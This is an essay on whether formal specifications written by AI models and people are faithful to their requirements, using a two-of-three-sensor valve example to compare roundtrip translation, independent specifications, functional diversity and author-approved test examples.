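A model that is given the program while it writes the specification may copy the program's errors into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the requirements and code for 903 faulty C programs without telling them about the faults. Only about a quarter of the resulting specifications were both valid and faithful to the requirement. The researchers judged faithfulness by running tests, which agreed only moderately with human judgement.

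Of the 2,709 specifications, 185 (6.8%) let the faulty program pass verification. The researchers classed 111 of these as following the program's wrong behaviour and 74 as too weak to exclude it. Correct programs passed more often, in 277 of 1,500 attempts (18.5%). If there were equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, about 27% of those that passed would be faulty, even though each would have a machine-checked proof.

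Wang, Chen and colleagues also had the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before seeing the code. This step alone raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680. Several rounds of revision raised it to 799. The models could still change this first reading once they saw the code, so reading the requirement separately may help only if the model can't change its reading afterwards.

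### Translating there and back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a check that needs no reference answer. A model translates a statement into formal language, translates the result back into English, and makes a second formal version from that English. A proof tool compares the two formal versions. In a trial on two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this comparison showed more drift in meaning than rules that passed.

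For the valve, the method would catch a model that switched between the readings but not one that consistently chose the wrong reading. If the first formal version requires a fixed pair of sensors, an accurate English translation will too, and so will the second formal version. The translation could still be useful if someone showed it to the requirement's author, because "The same two sensors must stay above 100 for five seconds" is easier to object to than the original sentence.

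*HyperLogic* (2026), a collection of logic problems, combines separate translations by two models with several audits and expert review, but acknowledges that shared misinterpretations may remain. Adding readers of the same text can reduce that risk, but catching a misreading that comes naturally to all of them requires information from another source.

### Two specifications instead of one

Another approach is to have separate people write separate specifications. The 1983 experiment by Kelly and Avizienis did not do this, as Knight and Leveson objected. One person wrote all three of its specifications, in English, in the formal language OBJ, and in PDL, a notation for program designs, so any misunderstanding of what the customer wanted would have appeared in all three. The 18 programs built from them had 21 related faults.

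Kelly's failure rates don't show whether the different notations helped. In Knight and Leveson's summary, a single program failed on 27% of 100 test inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 20%. If three programs each failed independently 27% of the time, at least two would fail on the same input about 18% of the time (3 × 0.27² − 2 × 0.27³). The observed 20% is close to that, so it gives no sign of strong dependence, but the inputs were few, and the published average combines groups that shared a specification with groups that didn't.

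PODS used two specifications for its three teams, but the faults that remained all came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Two specifications drawn from the same requirements can inherit the same gaps, which may have happened here.

Bishop concluded from the early experiments that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by ambiguity and incompleteness. He was less sure that a second specification was worthwhile, partly because the two might not be equivalent. Programs that correctly followed different specifications could then disagree, and voting would not resolve the disagreement. He expected projects to use a single good method unless they could prove that their specifications were equivalent.

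C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues came close to this when they checked two formal specifications for nuclear safety software against each other. For the valve, such a check would fail if one writer required a fixed pair of sensors and the other let the pair change. The change of sensors would be the counterexample, and the team could take it to whoever knows what the plant needs. A mismatch between the documents is useful because it appears while it is still easy to correct.

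The team has to pay for a second specification, for people who can write and compare formal documents, and for reconciling the two versions. Once the writers agree on a text, any mistake they both made ends up in every program. If both worked from a sentence that 95% of people misread, they would agree on the wrong reading about 90% of the time. A second writer is more useful if they learn what the system must do from another source, such as the plant's operators or its accident records. AI models can make it cheap to write a second document, but they don't make it cheap to find another source.

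### A second protection with a different function

Bishop worried that a project with many versions might achieve only "high conformity to the wrong specification". As a defence, he suggested functional diversity, where a second protection serves the same purpose by different means. A nuclear plant can have shutdown rods and boron-treated water to stop the reaction, and a concrete containment to limit the damage if they fail. In the Canadian CANDU reactors, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so the computers don't have to agree.

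Suppose the valve supplies fuel to a heater, and closing it prevents a tank from overheating. A mechanical relief valve that vents the tank at a certain pressure would also prevent an explosion, independently of the three sensors and the sentence about them. If the sensors change over in 5% of dangerous incidents, a misread requirement leaves the tank without its main protection in those incidents. A relief valve that fails one time in a hundred would reduce the unprotected share to 0.05%, provided it is as reliable in those incidents as in others. Somebody has to check that assumption, since a fast-spreading fire might both make the sensors change over and damage the relief valve.

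The second protection costs money to buy, test and maintain, and it can act when there is no danger. It also leaves the misreading in the program, where nobody may notice it until the relief valve opens. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, they may have designed neither protection to handle it. Some systems have no practical alternative function. Bishop's example is railway interlocking, which prevents signals from giving trains conflicting routes. He considered N-version programming viable there because the requirements are well established.

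*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) applies a related idea to software. It changes the form of a programming problem while keeping an exact correspondence between the old and new solutions. One program solves the original problem, another solves the changed version, and the method checks whether the two solutions match under that correspondence. The change should make both programs less likely to contain the same error. This seems promising for mistakes in reasoning, such as using the wrong circle around a triangle. It may do less for a misread phrase, because whoever changes the problem has to interpret the phrase first and can pass on the wrong reading.

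### Examples that the author has approved

An author can also add information that isn't in the text by stating what the system should do in a particular case. *Intent Formalization* (2026) counts even the expected output for one input as a formal statement of what the user wants. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), Lahiri proposed in 2024 that researchers judge whole formal specifications against such examples.

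The benefit depends on which examples the author sees. If we divide the valve's five seconds into one-second steps, and each of the three sensors is either high or low in each step, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns. Four of the eight combinations in each step have at least two sensors high, so the valve should close in 4⁵, or 1,024, patterns. Under the misreading, the same pair has to stay high throughout while the third sensor can be high or low in each step, which gives 2⁵, or 32, patterns for each of the three pairs. The total is 94 rather than 96 because the pattern with all three sensors high throughout belongs to every pair but counts only once. The two readings therefore give different results in 1,024 − 94, or 930, patterns.

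| Where the example comes from | Patterns | Patterns that expose the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | 32,768 | 930 (2.8%) |
| The valve closes under the author's reading | 1,024 | 930 (91%) |
| The valve closes under the misreading | 94 | None |
| The valve stays open under the misreading | 32,674 | 930 (2.8%) |

A randomly chosen case in which the valve should close would almost certainly expose the misreading, but people rarely choose examples at random. To illustrate the rule, most would have sensors 1 and 2 stay high the whole time, which is one of the 94 patterns on which the readings agree.

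A designer or assessor who has misread the sentence is in a worse position. None of their examples of the valve closing can reveal the mistake, and only about one in 35 of the cases where they expect it to stay open would reveal it. To propose the revealing example, in which sensor 3 takes over from sensor 1, they have to wonder whether the pair may change, but they already assume that it may not.

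Several methods make someone more likely to propose such an example. Agarwal and colleagues test specifications partly with "hacks", inputs that programming contestants write to break each other's solutions. These exposed errors that the official tests missed, probably because the contestants were looking for cases others had overlooked. Wang, Yuan and colleagues tell a model to name a possible flaw in a specification, then write a wrong answer that the flaw would let through. For the valve, a model could list what the sentence seems to hold fixed, such as the pair of sensors, and for each one, propose a case in which it changes. This can work even if the model would never choose the other reading itself.

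Recorded data are another source, and they don't depend on anyone's imagination. An operator could go through old sensor logs and mark when the valve should have closed, without seeing what the program would have done. If sensors sometimes change over in real incidents, the logs will contain the case that nobody thought of. Logs won't help with a new plant, or with incidents too rare to appear in them.

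There is some direct evidence that examples catch errors that proofs miss. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested AI models on writing formal specifications for 110 programs. In different attempts at one program, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications that were too weak, too strong and correct. The program passed verification each time, and only the tests showed which specifications were wrong. But the researchers already had suitable test suites, so the study doesn't show how well people would choose examples for a new requirement.

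The main drawback of this remedy is the time it takes the author, because each example settles only one point. The author should also state the result before seeing a model's answer, since it is easy to approve a plausible answer without working it out. Examples also can't correct the author's misunderstandings. If the author wrote 100 as the limit for equipment that is unsafe above 90, every example will repeat the error.

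Catching that kind of error means comparing the requirement with the world rather than with anyone's reading of it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a study of mathematical translation, describes a false inequality that a model translated faithfully into Lean. Of the study's three checks, only the one that tried actual numbers caught it. In the same collection of statements, the numerical check flagged 37 errors in the original mathematics, while a check on meaning flagged 12. The equivalent for the valve would be to use an experiment or an accident report to find the temperature at which the equipment fails.
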